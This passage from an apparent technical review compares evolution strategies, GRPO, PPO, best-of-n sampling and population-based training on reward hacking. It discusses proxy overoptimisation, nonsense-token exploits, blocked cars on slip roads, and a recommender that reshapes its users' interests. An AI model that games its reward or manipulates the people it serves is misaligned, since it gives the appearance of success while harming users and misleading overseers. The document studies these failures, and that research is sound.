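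They also left the hacked models out of the averages, so the first two rows describe only the GRPO runs that did not hack, and may rest on fewer than four runs each. This could explain why the GRPO runs without a KL penalty have the lowest average divergence of the four GRPO settings, even though the penalty is supposed to keep a model close to the original. If the hacked runs had moved furthest from the original model, removing them would produce this result. Chance could also produce it, since the standard deviations are nearly as large as the averages.

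A setting missing from the table is another sign of noise. Ten values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 include 0.0278, which lies between the two highest penalties shown. That setting's average reward presumably fell below the cut-off of 0.85, although the values on either side passed.

ES was clearly more consistent between runs than GRPO, though perhaps by less than Qiu and colleagues' headline figure, which is that the standard deviation of GRPO's reward was 15.5 times as high. That figure compares the least consistent GRPO setting with the more consistent ES setting. The most consistent GRPO setting had a standard deviation 4.75 times that of the less consistent ES setting.

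The table has no column for correct answers. Qiu and colleagues use the KL divergence as a stand-in, on the grounds that it correlates strongly with how well the model answers questions. They estimate it from sampled answers. For each token, they take the ratio $r$ of the original model's probability to the trained model's, and calculate

$$r - \ln r - 1.$$

If the trained model begins its answer with "Paris" 90 percent of the time and the original did so 30 percent of the time, the ratio is 1/3 and the estimate for that token is 0.43. If the trained model instead begins 90 percent of the time with a symbol that the original chose 0.009 percent of the time, the estimate is 8.2. Nonsense therefore tends to raise the divergence sharply. But a short wrong answer that the original model often gave would hardly raise it, so a low divergence does not guarantee correct answers.

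The methods also differed in decoding during training, with the ES copies using greedy decoding and GRPO sampling its tokens. Sampling alone can make a one-token exploit much easier to find. The experiment therefore compares two complete training recipes, and an ES run with sampled answers might have behaved differently.

### From no observed hacking to inherent resistance

Qiu and colleagues describe the result more strongly in some places than in others. In the experimental section of the preprint, they report no reward hacking by ES, and in the introduction they write that ES "consistently maintains reasonable behaviors". In the preprint's abstract, they more cautiously claim "less tendency to reward hacking". They use "reduced susceptibility" in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, and "less tendency" again on their conference poster.

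The paper's strongest claim is in its impact statement, which calls ES inherently less susceptible to reward hacking. An inherent property should hold for other rewards and other models, but the conciseness experiment used only one reward and one model. Canonical ES exploited a bug in Q\*bert, which is a reason to doubt that the property holds everywhere, although the policy there was a small network trained from scratch, not a large pretrained model.

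Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. One is that GRPO chooses randomly at every token, so it has many chances to sample a single action that hacks the reward, such as a nonsensical symbol. The other is that a hacked model usually lacks good neighbours in weight space.

The argument about neighbours would be most useful where an exploit and the intended behaviour score the same, as they do here. Zhang, Li and colleagues proved their result about flat solutions for this kind of tie, though under assumptions that a language model does not meet. A tie is also the easiest case for ES, because if symbols had earned more than words, a preference for good neighbours would have had to outweigh the extra reward.

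### When every perturbed copy does worse

A later study from the same laboratory complicates the argument about neighbours. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) compared the perturbed copies with the central model at each training step. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, which requires combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They used 30 copies per step and a $\sigma$ of 0.001, like one of the ES settings in the conciseness experiment.

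At the start, many copies scored better than the central model. Partway through training, the share of better copies fell to about zero, but the central model kept improving. The same happened with another language model, OLMo 2 7B, and with a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits.

This is possible because the z-scores in the ES update depend only on differences between copies. Suppose the central model solves 70 percent of the puzzles and its copies solve between 60 and 64 percent. The copies at 64 percent still get positive weights and those at 60 percent get negative ones, so the update moves towards the better directions. The update also averages away much of the random noise that made each copy worse than the central model. Dailey and colleagues tested the same 300 directions at different distances from the central model, and most directions that scored relatively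 well at a large distance also did so at a small one.

An honest Sudoku solver can therefore score poorly when its weights are perturbed at the noise scale that ES uses, and ES will still improve it. In the simplest case, the reward near the current weights curves downwards by the same amount everywhere. Averaging over the perturbed copies then lowers every point equally, so the direction in which reward increases stays the same. Only differences in curvature between regions can steer ES away from a solution whose perturbed copies score poorly. If ES has already started to climb an exploit of this shape, the low scores of the surrounding copies won't make it change direction.

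Dailey and colleagues did not study exploits, and their training sets had 800 problems rather than two prompts. The effect was stronger with more problems per step, so it may have been weak or absent in the conciseness runs. Poor neighbours may still have protected ES in those runs, but the results show that models that are not hacked can have poor neighbours too.

They also explain why practitioners don't simply use less noise. With a $\sigma$ of 0.0001 or 0.00025, some copies did beat the central model, but training made much less progress. Tiny changes to the weights make the score jump about erratically, and at small $\sigma$ these jumps hide the difference between good and bad directions. In a simplified model where the jumps have standard deviation $\sigma_\xi$ and the matrix $Q$ describes how the reward curves, the scale that gives the fastest improvement is

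$$\sigma_* = \left(\frac{2\,\sigma_\xi^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q^2)}\right)^{1/4}.$$

If the jumps on different questions are independent, scoring each copy on 16 times as many questions cuts $\sigma_\xi$ to a quarter of its value and halves the best $\sigma$. A laboratory that tuned ES for speed in this way would also unintentionally reduce whatever protection comes from averaging over perturbed weights.

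### Stalls on Countdown

The evidence that ES avoids stalls is broader than the evidence on exploits. Qiu and colleagues trained seven models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights on Countdown, using the same number of answers for each method. Accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points with ES, 17.9 with PPO and about 21 with GRPO.

The smallest model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, solved 0.1 percent of the problems before training. PPO raised this to 0.3 percent and GRPO to 0.5 percent at best, while ES reached 14.4 percent. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, a group of 30 sampled answers has only a 3 percent chance of containing a correct one, so GRPO rarely has a success to reinforce. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES can still improve the model because a perturbed copy may be better than the original.

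The gap seems to depend on the model and the training setup. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, William Hoy, Binxu Wang and Xu Pan trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a newer model with 4 billion weights, on Countdown and three other tasks. The model solved 20.5 percent of the Countdown problems before training, so GRPO had plenty of successes to learn from. The table gives the share of test questions the model answered correctly.

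| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

In this comparison, ES needed about 19 times as many answers as GRPO to reach roughly the same accuracy, though it avoids the computation of backpropagation. With 200 training prompts per task, 100 steps of ES took 600,000 answers (30 copies of the model answering every prompt at each step), while GRPO took 32,000 (eight answers per prompt for 20 passes through the data). Qiu and colleagues had found instead that ES usually needed less than a fifth as many answers as reinforcement learning to reach the same level. Their preprint lists sample efficiency among the advantages of ES, but the ICML abstract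 omits it.

### Large changes to the weights

ES and GRPO reached similar accuracy, but ES changed the weights far more. Hoy and colleagues also trained the model on the four tasks one after another, using 100 steps per task for ES, and measured the straight-line distance from the original weights. After the first task, the ES model had moved 87.3 and the GRPO model 1.0. After all four, the distances were 173.0 and 1.84. Across the four measurements, the ES model had moved between 87 and 107 times as far as the GRPO model.

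They attribute nearly all of this distance to a random walk. Every perturbed copy differs from the central model in all 4 billion weights, including in directions that hardly affect the task. When ES moves towards the copies that scored well, it takes on their irrelevant changes too.

In an idealised case, the reward depends on only one direction in weight space and rises steadily along it. Each ES step then moves the model along that direction by the learning rate $\alpha$ on average, so 100 steps move it $100\alpha$. In any other direction, each step is random with standard deviation $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of copies. These random steps partly cancel, so with 30 copies the model typically moves only about $1.8\alpha$ in one such direction after 100 steps. But there are 4 billion of these directions, and the combined movement across them is about $116{,}000\alpha$, more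 than a thousand times the movement that raises the reward.

For a model with $d$ weights, the average squared distance after $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T - \theta_0\|^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}.$$

With the settings Hoy and colleagues used, this predicts a distance of 86.8 after 100 steps and 173.7 after 400, very close to the measured 87.3 and 173.0. In a separate run of 500 steps, the squared distance grew at 96.4 percent of the predicted rate. They suggest that it fell 3.6 percent short because the reward keeps the weights from drifting randomly in directions that matter to the task.

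After the first task, the ES-trained model was only 87 from the original. With a $\sigma$ of 0.0015, every perturbed copy lies about 95 from the central model, so the trained model was still closer to the original than the copies that ES tested in its first step. Language models evidently tolerate a great deal of random change. GRPO's changes were small but concentrated. When Hoy and colleagues moved the original model along the direction of the GRPO update, accuracy rose quickly, then fell quickly once they went past the trained weights. Accuracy improved much more gradually along the ES direction.

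These GRPO models solved the tasks as intended, so a solution can be narrow in weight space without being an exploit. Hoy and colleagues also mixed the final ES and GRPO weights in different proportions and found no sharp loss of accuracy. The two solutions therefore lie in one connected region of good performance, despite the large distance between them. Mixing the weights of a model that solves a task as intended with those of a model that exploits it would show whether exploits lie in the same region. If they do, no drop in accuracy would separate them from the intended behaviour.

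Qiu and colleagues had noticed the random walk in their own models. For most of them, the weight changes after Countdown training were almost indistinguishable from random drift. The clearest exception was the conciseness experiment, where small changes were more common than a random walk would produce, so training towards short answers may have changed the weights more systematically than the other tasks did.

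### Drift on other tasks

The wandering can also change the model's answers on tasks other than the one it is being trained on. Hoy and colleagues measured how much each stage of training changed the model's answers on every task. Training on mathematics shifted its answers to the yes-or-no questions by a KL divergence of 0.23 with ES and 0.01 with GRPO. Training on chemistry shifted its chemistry answers by 1.10 with ES and 0.07 with GRPO. ES had a slightly lower divergence only on the first task, at 0.23 against 0.29. ES's low divergence in the conciseness experiment therefore does not extend to every kind of training.

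After all four tasks, the ES model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen by 3.7 points to 73.8 percent, while the GRPO model's had risen by 0.8 points to 78.3 percent. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the particular choice of questions is unlikely to explain the fall. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so changes of one or two points could easily be chance. All the results come from one model and one random seed, so another training run might give different figures. Hoy and colleagues cite a study by Abdi and colleagues that also found more forgetting with ES than with GRPO, in two smaller models.

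If the random walk causes the loss, smaller learning rates, fewer steps or more copies should reduce it. Ten times as many copies would cut the distance after four tasks from 173 to about 55, but would require ten times as many answers. In sequential training, performance on the earlier tasks deteriorated sharply with 300 ES steps per task instead of 100, which supports the prediction about steps.

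Forgetting does not affect the reward, so it is neither an exploit nor a stall. The conciseness reward also did not depend on whether answers made sense, so random drift could in principle have made them nonsensical. ES kept producing words, which suggests that 1,000 steps of drift were not enough to destroy the model's ordinary language. The reward did not push ES from a short correct answer towards symbols. An exploit that earned more than the intended answer would push ES towards that exploit, and the conciseness experiment does not show how ES would respond.

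### Broader coverage

Two models with the same accuracy can also differ in which problems they can solve. *Coverage* is the share of problems a model gets right in at least one of several attempts. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50 percent chance of solving each one on any attempt. Both have an accuracy of 50 percent. With ten attempts per problem, the first model's coverage is still 50 percent, while the second's is 99.9 percent.

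Dailey and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Ba, Zheng and colleagues credit ES with broader reasoning coverage than GRPO. This would fit the tendency of policy-gradient training to reduce the variety of a model's answers as entropy falls. Broader coverage could lead to more exploits or fewer, because a model that keeps many kinds of answer keeps honest alternatives to an exploit but may also keep rare exploits that a narrower model would have stopped producing.

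### A loophole that pays

A stricter test would use a loophole that yields more reward than solving the task as intended, and whose use researchers can detect automatically. One such setting is Deng and colleagues' mathematics problems, where models trained with plain reinforcement learning soon learned to use a loophole in the prompt.

Qiu, Hoy, Dailey and their colleagues did not use ES to train language models in a setting like this. Their graders for reasoning tasks were meant to leave little room for tricks. For example, the Countdown grader that Hoy and colleagues used accepts an expression only if it contains nothing but digits and arithmetic operators, uses each given number exactly once and equals the target. Good scores on these tasks show that ES can learn them, but don't show how it behaves when cheating is easier.

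Running ES on a planted loophole could also help distinguish between Qiu and colleagues' two explanations. If ES avoids exploits because it rarely samples a single hacking token, it should hack more often when its copies sample their answers than when they decode greedily. If it avoids them because models with parameters similar to a hacked model's score poorly, the decoding method should matter much less, and hacking should become more common as $\sigma$ shrinks.

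## Amount of optimisation: best-of-n sampling against reinforcement learning

Even with a planted loophole, one optimiser may exploit it more often than another because it reached a higher score. Suppose a CoastRunners boat can earn at most 1,000 points by racing, while circling in the lagoon earns 1,200. If ES stops improving at an average of 900 points and PPO reaches an average of 1,150, the PPO boat must be circling in at least some episodes, while the ES boat may never circle. ES would then look safer, even though PPO might also have been racing when it averaged 900 points.

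A fair comparison therefore fixes the amount of optimisation. One way is to compare the two policies at the same proxy reward. If both boats average 900 points, but one finishes 80 percent of its races and the other 50 percent, the difference reflects how each optimiser reached that score. The other way is to compare policies that have moved the same distance from the starting model, usually measured by KL divergence. Someone with a fixed computing budget may still prefer the weaker optimiser because it is weaker, but that is a different advantage from being less likely to find exploits for the same amount of optimisation.

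### How far best-of-n moves a model

*Best-of-n sampling* optimises a language model's answers without changing its weights. The model produces $n$ answers to a question, and the one with the highest proxy reward is selected. The selected answers follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary answers, so their KL divergence from the original model is greater than zero.

To calculate it, let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. If no single answer is likely, $u$ for a random answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The largest of $n$ such values has the density $n u^{n-1}$, which gives

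$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\,\ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=16$, the KL divergence is about 1.84 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). For $n=1000$, it is about 5.91 nats. Increasing it by another 4 nats would take nearly 55,000 answers per question.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper limit. In its example, a model gives one of two answers, each half the time. However large $n$ becomes, best-of-n can at most choose the better answer every time, which is a divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the $n$ samples, as with long answers, but its value can be far too high for one-word answers.

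Best-of-n sampling cannot raise the probability of any kind of answer by more than a factor of $n$. If the original model uses an exploit with a probability of one in a million, the best of 1,000 answers will use it with a probability of at most one in a thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the model that the previous update produced.

### A reward model in place of human judges

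Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n with PPO. Both methods optimised answers against a *reward model*, a language model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Measuring how good the answers really were would normally require a great many human ratings. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judgement, and called its score the gold reward.

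The researchers used the gold model to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. They then used each proxy to optimise a language model with 1.2 billion weights, either by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

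With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues described the gold reward with two curves, using $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the original model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. A larger $\beta$ makes the gold reward fall sooner. The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero, which is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

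The table shows how the curves can cross. Its constants are invented, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.15$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | Answers needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | about 150 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
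| 25 | about 200 billion | −1.25 | 1.29 |

Best-of-n looks better at a divergence of 4 and much worse at 25, although nobody could afford to run it that far.

Gao and colleagues chose the shape of the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1000$. They then ran an experiment with $n$ up to 60,000 (10 nats), and the curve predicted the result well. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

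Both curves are averages over many questions, and the scores for single answers are much more erratic. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100, about a tornado, raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000, about a pothole, had the highest gold score, 0.55.

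### Same distance or same proxy reward

PPO needed a much larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n to improve the answers by the same amount, and its gold reward also began to fall at a larger divergence. Gao and colleagues explain that best-of-n searches close to the original model, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. PPO builds each update on the last, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

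The two methods looked much more alike when compared at the same proxy reward. At first PPO had the lower gold reward for a given proxy reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher than that of best-of-n. So in this experiment, PPO, the gradient-based method, was no more prone overall to exploiting the proxy than best-of-n was at the same proxy reward.

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, because some changes to a model increase the divergence without raising either reward. Matching optimisers by proxy reward is therefore more reliable than matching them by KL divergence. KL divergence is still useful for following one method over time.

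In the same experiment, adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so the penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. It need not conflict with the mathematics experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, where a KL penalty greatly raised final accuracy under a faulty judge, because stopping the unpenalised runs early might have preserved much of that accuracy.

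### Why the true reward falls

An imperfect proxy doesn't by itself explain why the gold reward falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. An answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ then has an expected true reward of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\;\hat{x}.$$

If the two variances are equal, only half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward, but the true reward still keeps rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to unusual answers for which the proxy's learned rules no longer hold. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the proxy's training data, but padding an answer beyond the lengths in that data can raise its proxy score without improving the answer.

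Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a simple case in which a few bad answers account for all of the proxy's error. The original model gives a bad answer with probability $\varepsilon$, and the proxy overrates such answers by scoring them $\gamma$ higher than good ones. An ideal optimiser with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\beta$ here is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The share of bad answers becomes

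$$\frac{\varepsilon\,e^{\beta\gamma}}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\,e^{\beta\gamma}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 1$, bad answers make up 2 percent of the total at $\beta = 3$, 52 percent at $\beta = 7$ and 96 percent at $\beta = 10$. A moderate increase in optimisation can turn a rare fault into the model's usual behaviour. Checking the proxy on ordinary answers beforehand would probably miss the problem, since the proxy scores 999 in 1,000 of them correctly. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattering answers, Dandapanthula and colleagues found that reward hacking persisted when they corrected the judge with labels on the original model's answers, but decreased when they used labels on a sample that included more of the rare answers.

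### More capable agents and sudden changes

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the effect of the amount of optimisation outside language models. They designed nine faulty proxy rewards for four tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the number of weights in the policy by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some tests they instead varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

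More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, the decline came with a sudden change in behaviour at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call this change a *phase transition*.

One of these cases involves cars joining a motorway from a slip road. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road so that the far more numerous cars on the motorway could keep their speed.

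Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars on the motorway drive at 30 metres per second if the waiting car stays stopped, and that all 21 drive at 28 if it merges. The average speed is higher if the car stays stopped, at $20 \times 30/21 \approx 28.6$ metres per second. But if it waits ten minutes, the average time to cover a kilometre rises from 36 to about 60 seconds.

A tiny network could also stop the car, since it would only have to brake all the time. The larger networks therefore probably changed which policy training found, rather than which policies were possible. Network size can affect comparisons between optimisers for the same reason. Program size may have had a similar effect on comparisons involving the evolved Atari programs of Wilson and colleagues.

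A proxy can fail in this way even if it usually agrees with the true reward. Pan and colleagues found that the two rewards were positively correlated across episodes in every setting they measured except the merging cars, where the correlation was negative. Hacking still occurred in some of the settings with a positive correlation.

All the agents in the study learned by gradient-based methods, so the results show how exploitation varies within one family. Sudden changes still complicate comparisons between families. If two optimisers differ slightly in strength, one may be just below the threshold and the other just above it, and a test at a single budget would suggest a large difference between the methods. Measuring the true reward at many levels of proxy reward would show whether both methods change at the same point.

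Greater capability doesn't always make exploitation of the proxy worse. In one Riverraid setting, larger networks also did better on the true reward, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion weights exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion, but they tested only these two sizes.

### Reward hacking without training

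Best-of-n does not change the model's weights, so any reward hacking happens while the model is in use. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) define inference-time reward hacking as a fall in true reward once a parameter of the method passes some value, while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. For best-of-n, the parameter is $n$, and they call the value at which true reward starts to fall the *hacking threshold*.

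They compare the effect with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In one experiment, the proxy was correct except for the top 5 percent of answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. A single answer has a 5 percent chance of falling in that group, but the chance is 51 percent for the best of 14 and 92 percent for the best of 50.

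In a more realistic experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxies on the choices of a gold reward model, sometimes with 25 percent of the labels wrong. They used each proxy to choose among up to 12,600 answers per prompt. In some runs the gold reward rose and then fell as $n$ grew. In others the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, so it was best to use the original model's answers without selection.

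They prove that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. They describe reward hacking as inevitable for this class of methods, but the theorem also allows the true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The theorem helps in choosing $n$, because a single peak is easy to locate. Their algorithm for doing this, HedgeTune, needs true rewards for a sample of answers. *Soft best-of-n*, which chooses among the $n$ answers at random but favours those with higher scores, also avoided much of the decline when they tuned how strongly it favoured high scores.

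Khalaf and colleagues also show that a version of best-of-n with a random $n$ comes very close to the ideal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. When the two earn the same expected proxy reward, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats. This suggests that PPO's much larger divergence in the gold-model experiment came from the path its updates took, since earning the proxy reward did not require such a large change.

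### Later tests of the curves

Other researchers have since found the same rise and fall with different methods and rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The shape of a curve is therefore weak evidence about which kind of optimiser produced it.

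*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the pattern in reinforcement learning with rubrics, lists of criteria for marking an answer. On a set of medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240, then declined while the proxy score climbed to 72 percent.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with newer models to study the amount of training data behind the proxy. Their gold model had 70 billion weights, and their proxies, with 0.6 to 4 billion, learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

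$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the optimiser may use. Past $K \approx \ln M$, extra optimisation brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises this limit slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 40 percent.

The peak gold rewards fitted this law closely, both for best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers and for an idealised form of reinforcement learning. However, Aouad and colleagues simulated the reinforcement learning by reweighting the same 8,192 answers, without training a policy. Their result supports the view that the proxy's quality limits both methods, but PPO could still behave differently from the idealised form.

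Retraining the proxy on the optimised model's new answers should also delay the decline. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new proxy for each, adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model and found that the optimised model exploited the proxy less with each round, but improvements began to level off after three.

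### What carries over to evolution strategies

Best-of-n and ES both use only scores, but best-of-n chooses among finished answers from an unchanged model, while ES changes the weights and builds each step on the last. Over hundreds of steps, ES can make an answer common even if the original model almost never gave it, which best-of-n could not do with any practical $n$. The gold-model experiment is therefore not a comparison of black-box and gradient-based optimisation. The fitted constants and the formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ don't apply to ES, even if $n$ is the number of perturbed copies.

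The winner's curse should be weaker for ES than for best-of-n. Best-of-n picks a winner separately for each question, so an answer can win through a lucky error in its score. ES scores each perturbed copy on many questions, and averaging over 200 questions shrinks independent errors by a factor of about 14. But a proxy that overrates long answers on every question would still favour copies that write them. Policy gradients also combine evidence from many questions, so averaging distinguishes ES from best-of-n more than from GRPO.

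The warning about KL divergence applies especially to ES, because its random drift can change a model's answers without raising its reward. An ES model and a GRPO model at the same divergence may therefore have undergone very different amounts of useful optimisation. Qiu and colleagues reported a better trade-off between reward and divergence for ES on short answers, but for the same reason, this result does not measure how far ES exploits a proxy.

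A matched test would train copies of the same model with ES and GRPO against the same proxy, save both models regularly, and compare their gold rewards wherever their proxy rewards are equal. This comparison can only cover proxy rewards that both methods reach. If ES stalled below the proxy reward at which the GRPO model began to hack, the test could not show whether ES would also have led to hacking at that level.

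## Black-box search over hyperparameters and programs

ES and GRPO both have *hyperparameters*, settings that researchers choose before training starts, such as the learning rate, the perturbation scale or the strength of the KL penalty. They often make this choice with a second search, which trains a policy under many settings and keeps those with the best final scores. This search treats each training run as a black box, even if the training itself uses gradients, and it can affect which unintended solutions appear.

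### An inner loop and an outer loop

The *inner loop* trains a policy with its usual update, and the *outer loop* compares the results and changes the settings. The two loops can select for different behaviour because the inner update often uses an altered form of the reward, while the outer loop compares final scores. For example, discounting can cause a policy gradient to train the boat in CoastRunners to stay in the lagoon, even if there is a large but distant bonus for finishing the race. An outer loop that chose the discount by total points would select values close to 1, and the boat would learn to race. The outer loop corrects the inner one in this case, but it can also undo a restriction that a designer placed on the inner update on purpose.

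*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) describes an outer loop that runs while the policies are still learning. Population-based training (PBT) trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst learners with copies of the best, typically the bottom 20 percent with the top 20 percent, and randomly changes hyperparameters. The copies include both weights and hyperparameters, so the outer loop can select learned behaviour directly. With 40 learners, PBT raised the UNREAL agent's average score on a set of 3D game levels from 93 to 106 percent of human performance. Copying both weights and hyperparameters worked better than copying either alone.

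### A learner that changes its own future inputs

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether an outer loop can bring out behaviour that the inner loop alone does not learn. It focuses on learners that improve their scores by changing the inputs they will receive later. A news recommender, for instance, can increase its accuracy by getting better at predicting clicks or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

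Their simplest test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action. The table gives the reward for each step.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current step but reduces the next step's reward by 1. The inner loop was REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, so it counted only the current reward. Defection was the intended behaviour, because a learner that is trained only on current reward has no incentive to manipulate the future.

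Suppose a policy cooperates with probability $p$ at every step. Its average reward is

$$p - \frac{p}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{p-1}{2}.$$

The first term is the benefit of having cooperated in the previous step. The inner update treats the previous action as fixed, so only the second term affects the update, which lowers $p$. The outer loop compares the rewards the learners earn. A learner with $p = 0.9$ averages −0.05 and one with $p = 0.1$ averages −0.45, so selection favours the cooperative learner.

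The learners almost always defected without PBT, but with it they often cooperated most of the time, especially in large populations with short intervals between rounds of copying. Krueger and colleagues explain that a large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to spread that learner's behaviour.

A second test used prediction instead of a game. The learner had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess was zero for both. But guessing more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other in the next step. Such a guess added at least 0.25 to the average squared error in the current step but reduced the error in the next. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent didn't guess this way, but learners in large PBT populations often did.

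### Whether black-box selection was responsible

A gradient-based outer loop can also bring out this behaviour. When Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with REINFORCE as the outer loop, learners again cooperated, provided the interval was longer than one step. REINFORCE adjusted the policy to raise its total reward over the whole interval, which includes the later benefit of cooperating.

PBT also produced cooperation when the interval was only one step, so a longer time horizon cannot be the whole explanation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous step, and its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Selection by current reward can therefore favour cooperation even when later rewards are not counted.

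The same correlation can mislead a learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with a discount factor of zero, starting the learner just after a cooperative step and giving it an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. In 10 of 30 runs, it settled on cooperating most of the time. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect.

Their fix, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperation no longer improves a learner's relative score. With context swapping, the results of both tests were close to those without an outer loop, although learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time with a population of ten and an interval of one step.

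Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in that topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. Population-based training copied the most accurate of 20 recommenders every ten steps, without changing any hyperparameters.

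Over 20 trials, PBT improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the service. Better learning could explain part of these changes, so the methods were also compared at equal accuracy. PBT caused less change than ordinary training when accuracy was below 60 percent, and more when it was above.

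Context swapping did not help in this setting, perhaps because the copies of the service diverged and needed different recommendations. The simulation also had the influence on users built in, and the results held only if the mix of users could change faster than their interests. The experiment therefore shows that an outer loop can increase such influence, but not how strongly real recommenders are affected.

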